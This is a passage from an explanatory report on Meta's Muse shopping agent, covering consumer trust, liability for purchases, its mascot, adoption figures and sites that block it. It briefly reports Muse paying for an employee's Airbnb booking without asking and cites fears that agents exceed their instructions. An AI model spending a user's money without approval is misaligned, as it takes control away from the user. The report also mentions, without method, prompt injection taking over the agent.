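Approval makes consumers much more willing to let an agent act. Muse is supposed to fill the cart and then ask before paying, so Okta's result for actions that people can approve or undo is a better guide to Muse than the 37%. That result may still be too favorable, because it also covers actions people can undo, and Muse reliably offers only approval.

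The *Vogue* Business result may also apply more to clothes than to shopping in general, since an AI doesn't need to understand someone's style to reorder deodorant. Only 2% of the respondents said that AI consistently understood their personal style, and more than half had never used it to shop for fashion or beauty.

Survey questions about sharing card details also fit Muse poorly, because Link keeps the real card number from it. In the *Vogue* Business survey, 72% said they would not share their card details with AI, and only 15% of SEON's respondents would share financial information with an agent. Someone could refuse to share card details and still buy things through Muse. But this can reassure people only if Meta explains it and they believe the explanation.

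A more basic obstacle is that many people don't want to share their information with an agent. In SEON's survey, 34% would give an agent access to their calendar, 34% would share their purchase history, and 32% would share no information. Muse can do little for that last group, even on tasks that don't involve spending.

### Fraud, mistakes and loss of control

Visa surveyed consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand in 2025 and found that their top concerns about shopping agents were data privacy, the accuracy of purchases and loss of control. In SEON's survey, 20% of respondents said their main concern was a scammer gaining access to the agent or their accounts, and another 20% said it was the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission.

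Some specialists share these fears. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would like help with administrative tasks but doesn't trust Muse or OpenAI's agent Dots with email, banking details or health records. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Kovetz warned that agents could be "taken advantage of" or go beyond their instructions.

Muse's protections address some of these fears better than others. The one-time card numbers help prevent theft, and the approval requests help prevent unwanted purchases. Some *Vogue* Business respondents worried that automatic purchases would make them lose control of their spending. A prompt showing the total should also help with that.

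But an approval request works only if people can judge it. In SEON's survey, 43% of respondents were not confident they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate. Among Boomers, 61% had little or no confidence. People without that confidence may see an approval request as another possible scam.

Mistakes are harder for Meta to prevent with an approval prompt, since a user can approve the right amount for the wrong product. When SEON asked what would increase their trust, half of respondents chose human support when something goes wrong, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes, and 39% chose strong identity verification, while 23% said nothing would. Link already checks identity, but its refund guarantee covers only some mistakes. Good customer service from Meta might therefore win more buyers than another security feature.

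SEON and Okta sell products that companies might buy to reassure nervous customers, so they benefit when consumers look worried. That is a reason to pay attention to the wording of their figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Meta's privacy record and the Muse Image reversal

None of these results is specifically about Meta, which also has to overcome its own history. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, imposed a record $5 billion penalty on the company over privacy. A more recent case, two months before Muse launched, involved another product with the same name.

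Meta launched the image generator Muse Image in its Meta AI chatbot on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). Users could tag any public Instagram account in a prompt to generate new pictures using that person's photos as a reference. Meta excluded private accounts and people under 18. Everyone else was included by default and had to find a setting to opt out, according to The Next Web's *Meta killed its Muse Image AI feature three days after launch*.

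SAG-AFTRA, a union of more than 160,000 film and television workers, urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, and said anything other than a clear opt-in was unacceptable. The talent agency CAA also demanded documented consent. Zuckerberg publicly defended the tool's safety measures. Meta withdrew the feature less than 24 hours later, three days after its launch, and said it had "missed the mark".

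Meta has been more careful with money than it was with those photos, because users have to opt in before Muse can spend any. But the training setting is on by default, as the image feature was in July. Meta withdrew that feature quickly, but a purchase or a leak of someone's bank records is harder to undo.

Some evidence suggests that Meta's own users are less worried. Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI* reports that 36% of people who used Meta AI trusted AI to keep their personal data secure, the highest share for any tool but still a minority. ContentGrip's *Meta AI is the most trusted AI platform for personal data* puts the share among ChatGPT users at 20%. ContentGrip's title overstates the result, because the question was about AI in general and people who distrust Meta are less likely to use its chatbot.

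Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* gave Meta AI an above-average reputation score of 51.1, but described its position as "wide reach, unearned permission". The phrase fairly describes Muse too, since Meta can offer it to an enormous number of people through WhatsApp, but each of them still has to decide whether to connect a card.

### What people do in practice

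People often adopt technology they say they distrust. For *The AI-Powered Consumer*, the consulting firm Prophet (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 consumers in five countries and found that use of generative AI had risen from 45% in early 2024 to 73% in 2026. About two thirds of users were concerned about its effects. Prophet also reported that people were increasingly willing to share more personal data when they could clearly see the value.

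In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. Сизов (2026), in *Bank of America*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, wrote that customers were increasingly handing over their bank logins as personal assistants became more popular.

The surveys and the banks' reports could both be right if a minority of customers has moved quickly while most people wait. If 15% of American adults would share financial information with an agent, that is about 40 million people, enough for banks to notice. An agent inside a bank account may also only be checking the balance.

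Neither Meta nor Stripe has published data on purchases made through Muse, which would be the best evidence. Link's user count is no substitute, since most Link users stored a payment method for ordinary online shopping, and downloads of the Muse app don't show whether anyone has bought anything through it. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how many users have completed a purchase, as a share of all users, how many of those bought something again, and how often people reject the approval request.

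Until then, more people seem likely to let Muse pay than the most pessimistic surveys suggest, starting with cheap and familiar items. Someone who has watched an agent buy the right deodorant three times has a better reason to trust it than a survey respondent imagining the first purchase. One bad order could reduce that trust, particularly if the buyer has to pay for it.

### Who pays when Muse buys the wrong thing

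SEON asked who should be responsible if an agent completed a fraudulent transaction. Among people with an opinion, 65% chose the company behind the agent, 14% chose themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% the bank or card provider. Meta's and Link's terms instead hold users responsible for what their agents do. The terms of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta owns, also make users "solely responsible" for their agents, according to AINews.

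Alongside those contracts, federal law limits what customers can lose when somebody uses their card or account without authority. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and bank accounts. Regulation Z covers credit cards and sets the limit at $50. A customer's protection under these rules therefore depends on whether they authorized the purchase.

Suppose Muse shows its user a blue coat but orders a black one, and the user approves the $120 total with a fingerprint. The user authorized the payment and the shop sent what Muse ordered, so the rules on unauthorized payments probably won't help, and the user will have to return the coat or complain to Meta. The fingerprint prevents Muse from paying without the user's knowledge, but it also weakens the user's case afterward. If Muse had ordered the blue coat and the shop had sent the black one, the user could dispute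 the charge as with any other online order.

The law is less clear when an agent pays without asking, as Muse reportedly did with one employee's Airbnb booking. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, argues in a white paper that the limits on customers' losses may not apply. It explains that when customers give another person their card or payment credentials and that person makes payments they didn't intend, the customers may be liable instead of the bank. Under Regulation E, this lasts until the customer tells the bank that the other person no longer has permission.

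That rule was written for situations like lending a debit card to a relative who then makes a purchase the owner didn't approve. A court might not treat Muse as a person. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may "unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. Even Kelvin Chen, the association's head of policy and a co-author of its white paper, has treated the question of liability as open. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), based on an interview with Chen, concludes that no one has a clear answer yet.

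If an attacker takes control of Muse through a prompt injection, the customer has a better argument, because they gave permission to Muse and not to the attacker, but this could be hard to prove. When software uses a customer's own phone, internet address and login, it looks like the customer to the bank, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Muse's activity log could be useful evidence if the bank accepts it.

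Collins (2026) reported in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* that banks were telling customers they were on their own if an agent made a mistake or someone hacked it. On 24 November, Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents to its online banking agreement that makes customers responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). This includes the agents' mistakes, according to Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026), an article on the Swedish site Realtid.

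A bank's terms can't cancel customers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Bank of America's warning allows for those rights, stating that customers could be responsible for an agent's activity, "subject to applicable consumer protections" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). These warnings mainly concern people who give an agent their bank login, which Muse doesn't need for a card purchase through Link. Paying through Link is therefore both legally and technically safer than giving Muse access to a bank account.

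Representative Sam Liccardo wrote on 27 October that Congress must determine who is liable when agents exceed their authority. LampLighter's *Bank of America* (2026) shared his post on the Drudge Retort site. Regulators may act sooner than Congress. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that they were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to make customers bear the losses.

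## Jolly, the mascot, and the use of a cute character to win trust

Jolly is the smiling, fuzzy creature with rosy cheeks that represents Muse. Users can change its appearance in the app, and Meta also uses it to promote the agent. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) described it as a bet that a friendly face will make people more willing to trust an agent with their inbox and credit card. Jolly doesn't affect what the Sentinel blocks. It could make Muse safer or more dangerous only by influencing which accounts users connect and which requests they approve.

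### Names, avatars and memes

From the first day, users could name their agent, create an avatar for it and customize how it communicates, as Axios reported. The avatar doesn't have to look like Jolly; The Verge's reviewer chose a purple cat. On 5 November, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced that the app would also get a voice and "expressive avatars".

Jolly soon appeared outside the app. Alexandr Wang posted Jolly memes on X, and in late September The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* reported that Meta employees were promoting the character with suggestive memes. Spotify and GitHub posted their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services worked with Muse. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry who runs a public relations firm, told Sataua that the mascots were "entirely marketing".

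Jolly came from Muse's lead designer, Alex Cornell, rather than the marketing department, though Zitron has a point about how Meta uses the character. Mona Sarantakos, who leads the Muse product, explained its origin on Lenny's Podcast in November, and ifeng published the interview in Chinese as *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026). Cornell used a simple prompt to generate a small creature for the first prototype. It was asleep when the app opened and slowly woke up. Its name, Jolly Bot, came from Cornell's nickname for a daughter.

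The team expected someone from marketing to replace the creature with a logo. Meanwhile, the designers thought of giving it headphones and animations and letting users change it, and it became harder to remove. Zuckerberg liked it too. According to Sarantakos, Meta didn't decide to keep it until about a week before the launch. Sataua wrote that Meta gave Muse its mascot after the launch, but Sarantakos worked on the product and is the better source. Meta may have started promoting the character later.

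### Why Meta didn't want a logo

Sarantakos said that a corporate logo is the last thing people want to face when they are talking to something so personal, and that Muse should feel as if it belongs to the user, with Meta in the background. The team chose chat bubbles because people mostly communicate with a human assistant by message. In its launch post, Meta likewise said that talking to Muse works "just like messaging another person".

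This is a sensible way to make an agent pleasant to use, but it is awkward for Meta to be in the background on the screen when it runs the servers and trains on people's conversations unless they opt out. A logo would remind users of this while they are deciding what to share, and some of those who distrust Meta would probably share less.

Sarantakos also said that the team had a saying, "Trust is a must", and spent a long time on reliability and security. Unlike Jolly, which can only make people trust Muse more, that work can make Muse more trustworthy.

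### Muse Charm

On 23 September, at its Connect conference, Meta showed Muse Charm, a pocket device with the user's animated character on its screen. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026) compared it to a Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s. By 4 December, Meta was selling it to adults in the United States for $299, including 12 months of mobile data, according to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026).

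To use the Charm, people press a button on its side, unlock the device with a fingerprint and speak. They can ask a question or give Muse a task to do in the background. The device has a 2-inch touchscreen, a speaker, microphones, two cameras and its own 5G connection, so it needs a phone only for the initial setup. Meta promises up to 24 hours of use on one charge.

The cameras let people show Muse things, such as an item for their shopping list. Meta says the cameras capture images only when the user asks or taps the screen. The Charm can also take notes during meetings, which affects everyone in the room.

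Users can also answer approval requests on the Charm. One picture on Meta's product page shows a price alert with an offer to book a cheaper flight to Rome. A 2-inch screen has room for the price and the destination, but the user would have to scroll to check the dates, the baggage allowance and the cancellation terms. People who approve a booking there may be relying on Muse to get those details right.

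Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, who came to Meta from Apple, led the Charm's design. They told Cool Hunting on 30 November how they had tried to earn the trust of people wary of Meta. Sorrentino's motto is "Every new tool is cold, until an artist warms it with intent." Their studio, whose first hires arrived in February, turned a 3D-printed experiment into a product in less than a year.

### Experiments with humanlike machines

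Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether this kind of warmth raises trust in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), by comparing two machines that worked equally well but differed in how human they seemed. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third used the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice.

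People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, according to their own ratings and to measures of their behavior and bodily reactions. In a simulated crash caused by another driver, they also blamed Iris less than the nameless car. If the same applies to Muse, someone who has named their agent might forgive it more easily for ordering the wrong coat.

The two cars had the same driving ability, so the extra trust came from how the researchers presented Iris. The experiment doesn't show whether the name, the gender or the voice mattered most. Muse also offers a name and a voice, but Iris had no cute face, so the result is only indirect evidence about Jolly.

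In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which means the average person who met the humanlike robot would respond more favorably than about 69% of those who met the plain one.

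However, humanlike features did not make people feel safer around the robots or improve performance on tasks. The first result is some evidence against the fear that a friendly character makes an agent seem safe, but it is weak because feeling safe near a robot is mostly about physical harm, while Muse's users have to worry about their email and money.

### Trust that doesn't follow reliability

More trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's reliability. Someone with calibrated trust in Muse might let it search eBay unsupervised, because it has done that well for weeks, but still check every detail of a flight booking.

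Jolly can't help with this calibration as long as it looks equally cheerful whether Muse is right or wrong. The employee who received two unexplained bank balances with a fishing forecast would have learned nothing about the balances from Jolly's face.

A humanlike appearance may even make people slower to lose trust when they should. *Almost Human* (De Visser and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more humanlike, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain.

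This resilience can be useful if it stops people from abandoning a good tool after one mistake. But in the experiments the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were increasingly wrong to do so. Muse's users would face the same problem if an update made it less reliable at shopping.

De Visser and colleagues also found that the differences mostly disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person would. A plain computer could therefore keep people's trust about as well as an avatar if it responded to its mistakes in a human way. Muse already writes in fluent, personal language, which could account for most of the trust people place in it, so Jolly may add less than its critics fear.

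### Whether Jolly encourages people to share too much

Lidia Velkova, an executive director at Clever Together Futureproof, thinks cute characters make powerful AI systems look harmless, so people share more and question less. According to *Meta、OpenAI為AI助理添吉祥物 專家憂用戶信任度過高* (何, 2026), she cited research finding that babylike features made people trust social robots more and that humanlike chatbots got people to disclose more about themselves. The article doesn't name the studies or say how large the effects were.

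Sarah Saska, who studies technology and society, pointed out that companies tell investors and regulators about AI's power and unsolved safety problems, but present the same technology to consumers as friendly and fun. Meta has done both with Muse. It offers security researchers a bounty for prompt injections, and it presents Muse to everyone else with Jolly, a rosy-cheeked mascot.

Kate Winick, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, reportedly worries that criminals could steal the data people share with Muse or that Meta could misuse it. Her argument doesn't depend on Jolly, but the character would increase that risk if it gets people to share more.

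Fairplay, a nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, also criticized the Meta and OpenAI mascots in a statement on 30 September. Muse is only for adults, but a child who sees a fuzzy creature on a parent's phone won't know that. Adults can find the style off-putting too. In *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture* (Fear, 2026), a writer for the design site Creative Bloq complained of feeling infantilized.

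One argument for giving agents characters is that agents are hard to explain. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that people would rather talk about their "Roomba" than their "autonomous robotic vacuum". He also saw a danger that consumers may infer from a cute character that the agent is safe and trustworthy. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026) argued that six months earlier a patient user could have used other agents to do everything Muse did, and that Muse's design might be why agents finally made sense to ordinary people. As a product designer, Polat has a professional interest in design being important, but OpenClaw's difficult setup supports the argument.

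A character can also make an agent's work easier to notice. OpenAI says the animations of its own characters show users when an agent is working. In Muse, users also open the activity log through the avatar. Meta could go further and change the character's appearance when Muse is reading private messages or is about to pay for something, so that the feature critics accuse of distracting people would give them useful information.

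Both sides could be right about different users. Jolly may help people who are too intimidated to try an agent, but it may also make people more careless if they already approve requests too quickly.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published data on whether Jolly changed what users allow Muse to do. Muse's popularity doesn't show that it did, because the app was also free, easy to set up and heavily advertised. General evidence about mascots doesn't show it either. Creative Bloq's *From Microsoft Mico to Apple's Little Finder Guy* cites research which found that campaigns with mascots were 37% more likely to increase market share, but that research predates the boom in generative AI, and a company can gain market share without becoming more trusted.

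Meta could test Jolly's effect on trust by showing the mascot to a random half of new users and a plain icon to the rest, then comparing how many in each group let Muse send email as well as read it. If 30% of the icon group did so, about 8,400 people in each group would give Meta an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 32%. Meta could also compare how often each group rejected requests that contained a mistake. If people with Jolly connected more accounts and still caught as many errors, the critics would have less reason to worry.

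An anecdote from Sarantakos suggests that seeing a peer use Muse influences people more than any mascot. She was discussing Muse with the parents of her children's friends, who had seen the advertising but didn't really know how to use the product. One mother passed her phone around to show what she did with it, and two people downloaded Muse on the spot. Sarantakos concluded that no amount of advertising works as well as watching someone you can identify with.

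### Dots, Mico and Clippy

OpenAI introduced its agent Dots on 29 September with colorful characters that can wear berets, bow ties or glasses. Users can get started without choosing a character or a name. OpenAI told Sataua that distinct names and looks help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, which is a more practical reason than the one Sarantakos gave for Jolly.

Microsoft's assistant Copilot has an animated character called Mico. Mico's best-known predecessor is Clippy, the paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. Clippy was friendly, but it interrupted people who hadn't asked for help, and many users found it more annoying than useful. Muse's unrequested messages could annoy users in the same way.

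The designer who wrote Creative Bloq's article had worked on Nomi, a character in cars made by the Chinese company NIO. Nomi has moods and small animations to keep drivers interested for as long as they own the car. It can also withdraw when the driver is tired or children are asleep in the back.

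## How many people downloaded Muse and kept using it

Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, estimated that Americans downloaded the Muse app more than 10 million times in the 40 days after its launch on 8 September 2026, and that about 2.5 million people were using it each day by mid-October. Zuckerberg gave Meta's own main figure on 21 October, telling analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press).

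### The first 40 days

Muse started slowly. On 11 September, Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* that Americans had downloaded Muse about 83,000 times on Apple devices. The Meta AI app had 108,000 US downloads at its debut, and Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had 4.3 million on its first day. The timing may have hurt Muse, since Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a case that US states brought over its social networks.

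Muse rose from fourth to second place on Apple's US chart between 9 and 10 September. By another estimate, it had 902,000 downloads after six days, compared with 773,000 for the Meta AI app. It reached first place among free apps on Apple's US chart on 18 September. Four days later, Revell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* that Muse ranked ahead of ChatGPT.

Muse reached 5 million downloads in 22 days, a pace only 23 apps had ever matched, according to Hutchinson's *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026). It passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days. By 21 October, Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million US downloads and 10.9 million worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).

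Muse passed 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Only 11 other apps had done so that fast since Sensor Tower began tracking apps in October 2015, according to *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site 男子ハック. Most were games, and the latest was Threads in July 2023.

The two earliest counts, 83,000 and 902,000, can be reconciled because they cover different periods. The first covers only Apple devices in the United States over roughly two days, while the second covers six days and may include Android phones. Reaching the second count from the first would have required about 200,000 downloads a day, close to Muse's average of 227,000 a day over its first 22 days. Android probably contributed little at first, because Muse ranked only 338th in the Productivity category of Google's app store when it was already second on Apple's chart.

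Apple's chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so Muse's first place doesn't mean that it had more users than ChatGPT. Most Americans who wanted ChatGPT on their phones already had it by September 2026.

### How outsiders count downloads

Apple and Google don't publish exact download counts, so companies like Sensor Tower estimate them. These companies combine download figures from some developers with other data that they don't disclose. Chart positions can help them estimate downloads for other apps. If several apps with known figures get about 50,000 downloads a day near tenth place, another app in that position probably gets a similar number. These estimates are likely to be less reliable at the very top of the chart, where there are few other apps to compare.

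Download counts leave out people who use Muse only through WhatsApp or the muse.ai website. Apptopia, another company that measures apps, gave a similar warning about its own figures for Google's Gemini, which has many uses outside the mobile app. The undercount could be larger for Muse because of WhatsApp, but Meta has not said how many people use it there.

Some of the people counted have never used Muse. They may have installed the app but given up when it asked for access to their email. Someone who installed it on both a phone and a tablet may also be counted twice.

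Zuckerberg's figure of more than 10 million accounts is close to Sensor Tower's estimate of 10.9 million downloads, even though Meta and Sensor Tower counted different things in different ways, so Sensor Tower's total is probably about right. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, because someone who uses Muse on WhatsApp or the website can have an account without downloading the app. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of regular use, since it presumably includes people who signed up in September and never came back.

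### Retention after one and two weeks

Retention is the share of new users who still use an app a given number of days after installing it. Sensor Tower compared Muse's retention in the United States with the average for three chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

| | Muse | Average of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 30% | 19% |
| After 14 days | 23% | 16% |
| 14-day figure as a share of the 7-day figure | 77% | 84% |

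Muse did clearly better than the average on both dates, but it still lost most of its new users within a week, as these apps usually do.

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that Muse's retention fell faster than its rivals' in the second week, shrinking its lead from 11 percentage points to 7. If both kept falling at the same weekly rates, the lead would be gone about six weeks after installation. This is not a forecast, because losses usually slow once only regular users are left, but two weeks is a short time to judge an agent meant to help people for years.

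One rival could also have done much better than the average. If ChatGPT kept 30% of its users after a week and the other two kept 13.5% each, the average would still be 19%, but Muse would only have tied with ChatGPT.

Retention is harder to interpret for an agent than for a chatbot. Muse sends reminders, suggestions and approval requests, which give people a reason to open the app even when the message is a nuisance. But someone who uses Muse through WhatsApp may not open the app for weeks. Sensor Tower's figures don't show whether a user came back to plan a trip or to turn off notifications.

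### Daily users and total downloads

Sensor Tower estimated that 2.5 million people used Muse on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier. That is equal to about 23% of the 10.9 million total downloads.

Some of Friday's users would not have opened Muse on Thursday, so the ratio doesn't mean that 23% of the people who downloaded it used it every day. The other 77% had not necessarily abandoned it, because a person might need Muse only once a week to look for flights. The ratio happens to equal the 14-day retention figure, but retention follows people from the day they installed the app, while the ratio mixes people who had used Muse for five weeks with people who had just found it.

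Muse gained about 280,000 downloads a day between its 22nd and 40th days, if the 5 million and 10 million totals cover roughly the same countries. If most new users opened the app as soon as they downloaded it, roughly one in nine of the people who used Muse on 16 October had installed it that day.

At that pace, Muse would have gained nearly 2 million downloads in the week before 16 October, while its daily audience grew by about 330,000. That is about six downloads for each additional daily user. Most of the new downloads therefore came from people who either replaced users who had left or don't use Muse every day.

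Weekly figures need the same caution because they include new users. Hutchinson cited a report by The Information that Muse had more than 3 million weekly users around the end of September, and took it as a sign that the app was maintaining interest. Muse was then about three weeks old and had 5 million downloads. At its average pace, around 1.6 million of those downloads would have come in the previous week, so as many as half of the weekly users could have been new.

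The growth in daily use is better evidence that people found Muse useful, particularly because the market for AI apps had been shrinking. Apptopia reported that the category, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, declined by 3.4% in August and was 13.9% below its May peak. Copilot's consumer app fell from 1.1 million daily users in the United States in March to 181,000 in July.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

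ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days, according to the Sensor Tower data that 男子ハック reported. Grok had 500,000 and Claude had 200,000. Muse's total of more than 10 million was over twice that of the other three combined.

Worldwide, however, ChatGPT was ahead, with about 15 million downloads in its first 40 days against 10.9 million for Muse. Much of the gap is explained by where the apps were available. The ChatGPT app was limited to the United States at first, but OpenAI soon opened it to many other countries, while Muse was available only in the United States and Canada until late November.

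The American comparison also has problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT's iPhone app in May 2023 and the Android version about two months later, so the data for its first 40 days probably include only Apple devices, while Muse was on both systems from the start. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT on its website, which opened in November 2022, and many of them had no urgent need for an app.

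Muse also arrived more than three years later, when far more people had used an AI product. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had no comparable way to promote its first app. Muse's app spread faster than ChatGPT's in the United States, according to the 40-day figures, but a startup's agent of the same quality would probably have spread much more slowly.

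The Meta AI app is in some ways a fairer comparison because Meta also made it. Muse had 17% more downloads than Meta AI after six days, a much smaller lead than it had over ChatGPT. But six days is a short period, and Meta may have advertised the two apps differently.

### How much Meta advertised Muse

Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in roughly the first 20 days of October. 男子ハック specifies that these are shares of Meta's US spending. Muse rose from 73rd in September to 21st in October among US brands ranked by how often people saw their ads.

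These percentages don't show how much Meta spent, as EconoTimes pointed out. They may also overstate the increase. Muse was out for only 23 days of September, so if Meta didn't advertise it before the launch and spent evenly through the month, Muse's share after the launch was already about 30%.

Nobody outside Meta can tell how many downloads the advertising produced. Muse reached the top of Apple's chart in September, before its share of the spending rose, so the October campaign can't explain its early success. But Meta was advertising it heavily in September too, and companies usually spend more on products that are already doing well. Meta could measure the effect by withholding the ads from a random group of people and comparing their download rate with that of people who were still eligible to see them.

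Advertising could also affect retention. People who sought out Muse in its first weeks were probably more interested in agents than those who tapped an ad in October. The 14-day figure includes only people who installed Muse by early October, so it mostly reflects the earlier group. Retention among later users may be lower.

### After October

Meta appears not to have published a newer count of Muse users by 7 December. If downloads had continued at the pace of early October, they would have reached about 24 million by then, but new apps rarely keep growing as fast as they do in their first weeks. Meta's next obvious chance to update the count is its quarterly results, normally due in late January.

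Canada was the first country outside the United States to get Muse, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The app was still limited to the United States on 11 September. In late September, Matt Robb, who lives in Toronto, posted about his Muse inviting a buyer to pick up a keyboard, so the app must have become available in Canada between those dates.

Sensor Tower's estimates imply about 700,000 downloads outside the United States by 21 October. If nearly all of them were in Canada, they would equal about 1.7% of the country's population, compared with 3% in the United States. Canadians had less time to download the app, so the difference doesn't show that they were less interested.

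Muse reached the United Kingdom on 24 November and the European Union on 7 December. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU* (Levytam, 2026) reported it in Apple's German, French and Italian app stores that day, and iTouch.hu also listed Romania. The EU has about 450 million people, more than the United States and Canada combined. Worldwide downloads could therefore rise for months even if Americans lost interest, and only separate figures for each country would show the American decline.

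### How the EU version differs

Europeans get largely the same agent as Americans, including the free tier and paid plans. Meta promoted it with local examples, such as finding fashion in Milan based on the user's saved Instagram videos.

Some practical details were unclear on launch day. Meta said Muse would work with local partners but didn't name them, and it published no prices for individual EU countries, according to GeekRadar. iTouch.hu wrote that Meta hadn't confirmed whether WhatsApp access covered the whole EU. Later that day, *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) reported that users could chat with Muse in WhatsApp but didn't say whether this applied in every country.

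Paying is probably the most noticeable difference, since Link's agent wallet was not open to people with European accounts.

As in the United States, Meta trains on Europeans' conversations unless they opt out. It says that opting out also keeps their earlier conversations out of any future training. In its EU announcement, Meta says it excludes interactions that contain private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages, from training altogether. This could be an important protection because reading email is one of the main uses of Muse. It is unclear whether the same exclusion applies to Americans.

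The European Commission confirmed in late November that Meta had announced the launch, but did not approve it, according to Schock. Muse is not currently a "core platform service" under the Digital Markets Act, iTouch.hu reports. That law places extra duties on the largest technology companies, such as giving competitors fair access, but only for services that the Commission has designated. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp are designated, so the law could still affect how Meta uses them to promote Muse.

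## Banks, shops and booking sites that refuse the agent

Muse's users can let it act for them, but they can't consent on behalf of Amazon or a bank. An online shop keeps its customers' orders and addresses on its own servers and sets the conditions for using those servers. In autumn 2026 many people found that a company they did business with would not deal with their agent.

### How a site turns an agent away

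Some of these refusals are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes deliberate blocks from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's contents in bulk. Websites have long had automatic defenses against scrapers and fraud, which look for signs such as a visitor loading pages faster than a person could read them or connecting from a data center.

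Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its visits come from a data center even when the user is at home. This could explain why United's website rejected Wright's login even though Wright typed it personally.

A site's owner has to recognize a particular agent to block it on purpose. Every browser sends websites a short label, called a user-agent string, which normally gives the browser's name and version. An agent's developer can name the agent in this label or leave the label looking like an ordinary browser's.

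### Amazon

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, twelve days after the launch, citing security, privacy and transparency. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant, Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Meta refused, according to Kitson's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (2026), and people who tried to use Muse in the store began seeing an automatic message about unauthorized access.

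Muse's users now have to place their Amazon orders themselves, and Muse probably can't include Amazon when it compares prices. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

The privacy argument has some substance. An agent logged in to Amazon can see years of orders, and Amazon can't check what happens to that information on Meta's servers. Security is a less convincing reason to block purchases in particular, since Muse is supposed to get the user's approval before it pays.

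Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. When Amazon sued the AI startup Perplexity over a similar agent, Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A person shopping for deodorant may notice a sponsored brand or add razors to the cart, while an agent told what to buy is less likely to do either.

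### JPMorgan Chase

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts on 13 October that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in because it was too risky for clients and the bank, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026), whose title quotes him. A spokesperson said JPMorgan blocks outside agents when it detects them trying to get into an account with a customer's login details.

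The bank has good reason to object to shared passwords, because anyone who has one can do nearly everything the customer can. JPMorgan still supports open banking, in which customers authorize the bank to share certain data with another company without handing over their password. Muse gets financial data in a similar way through Plaid, a company that can supply balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details.

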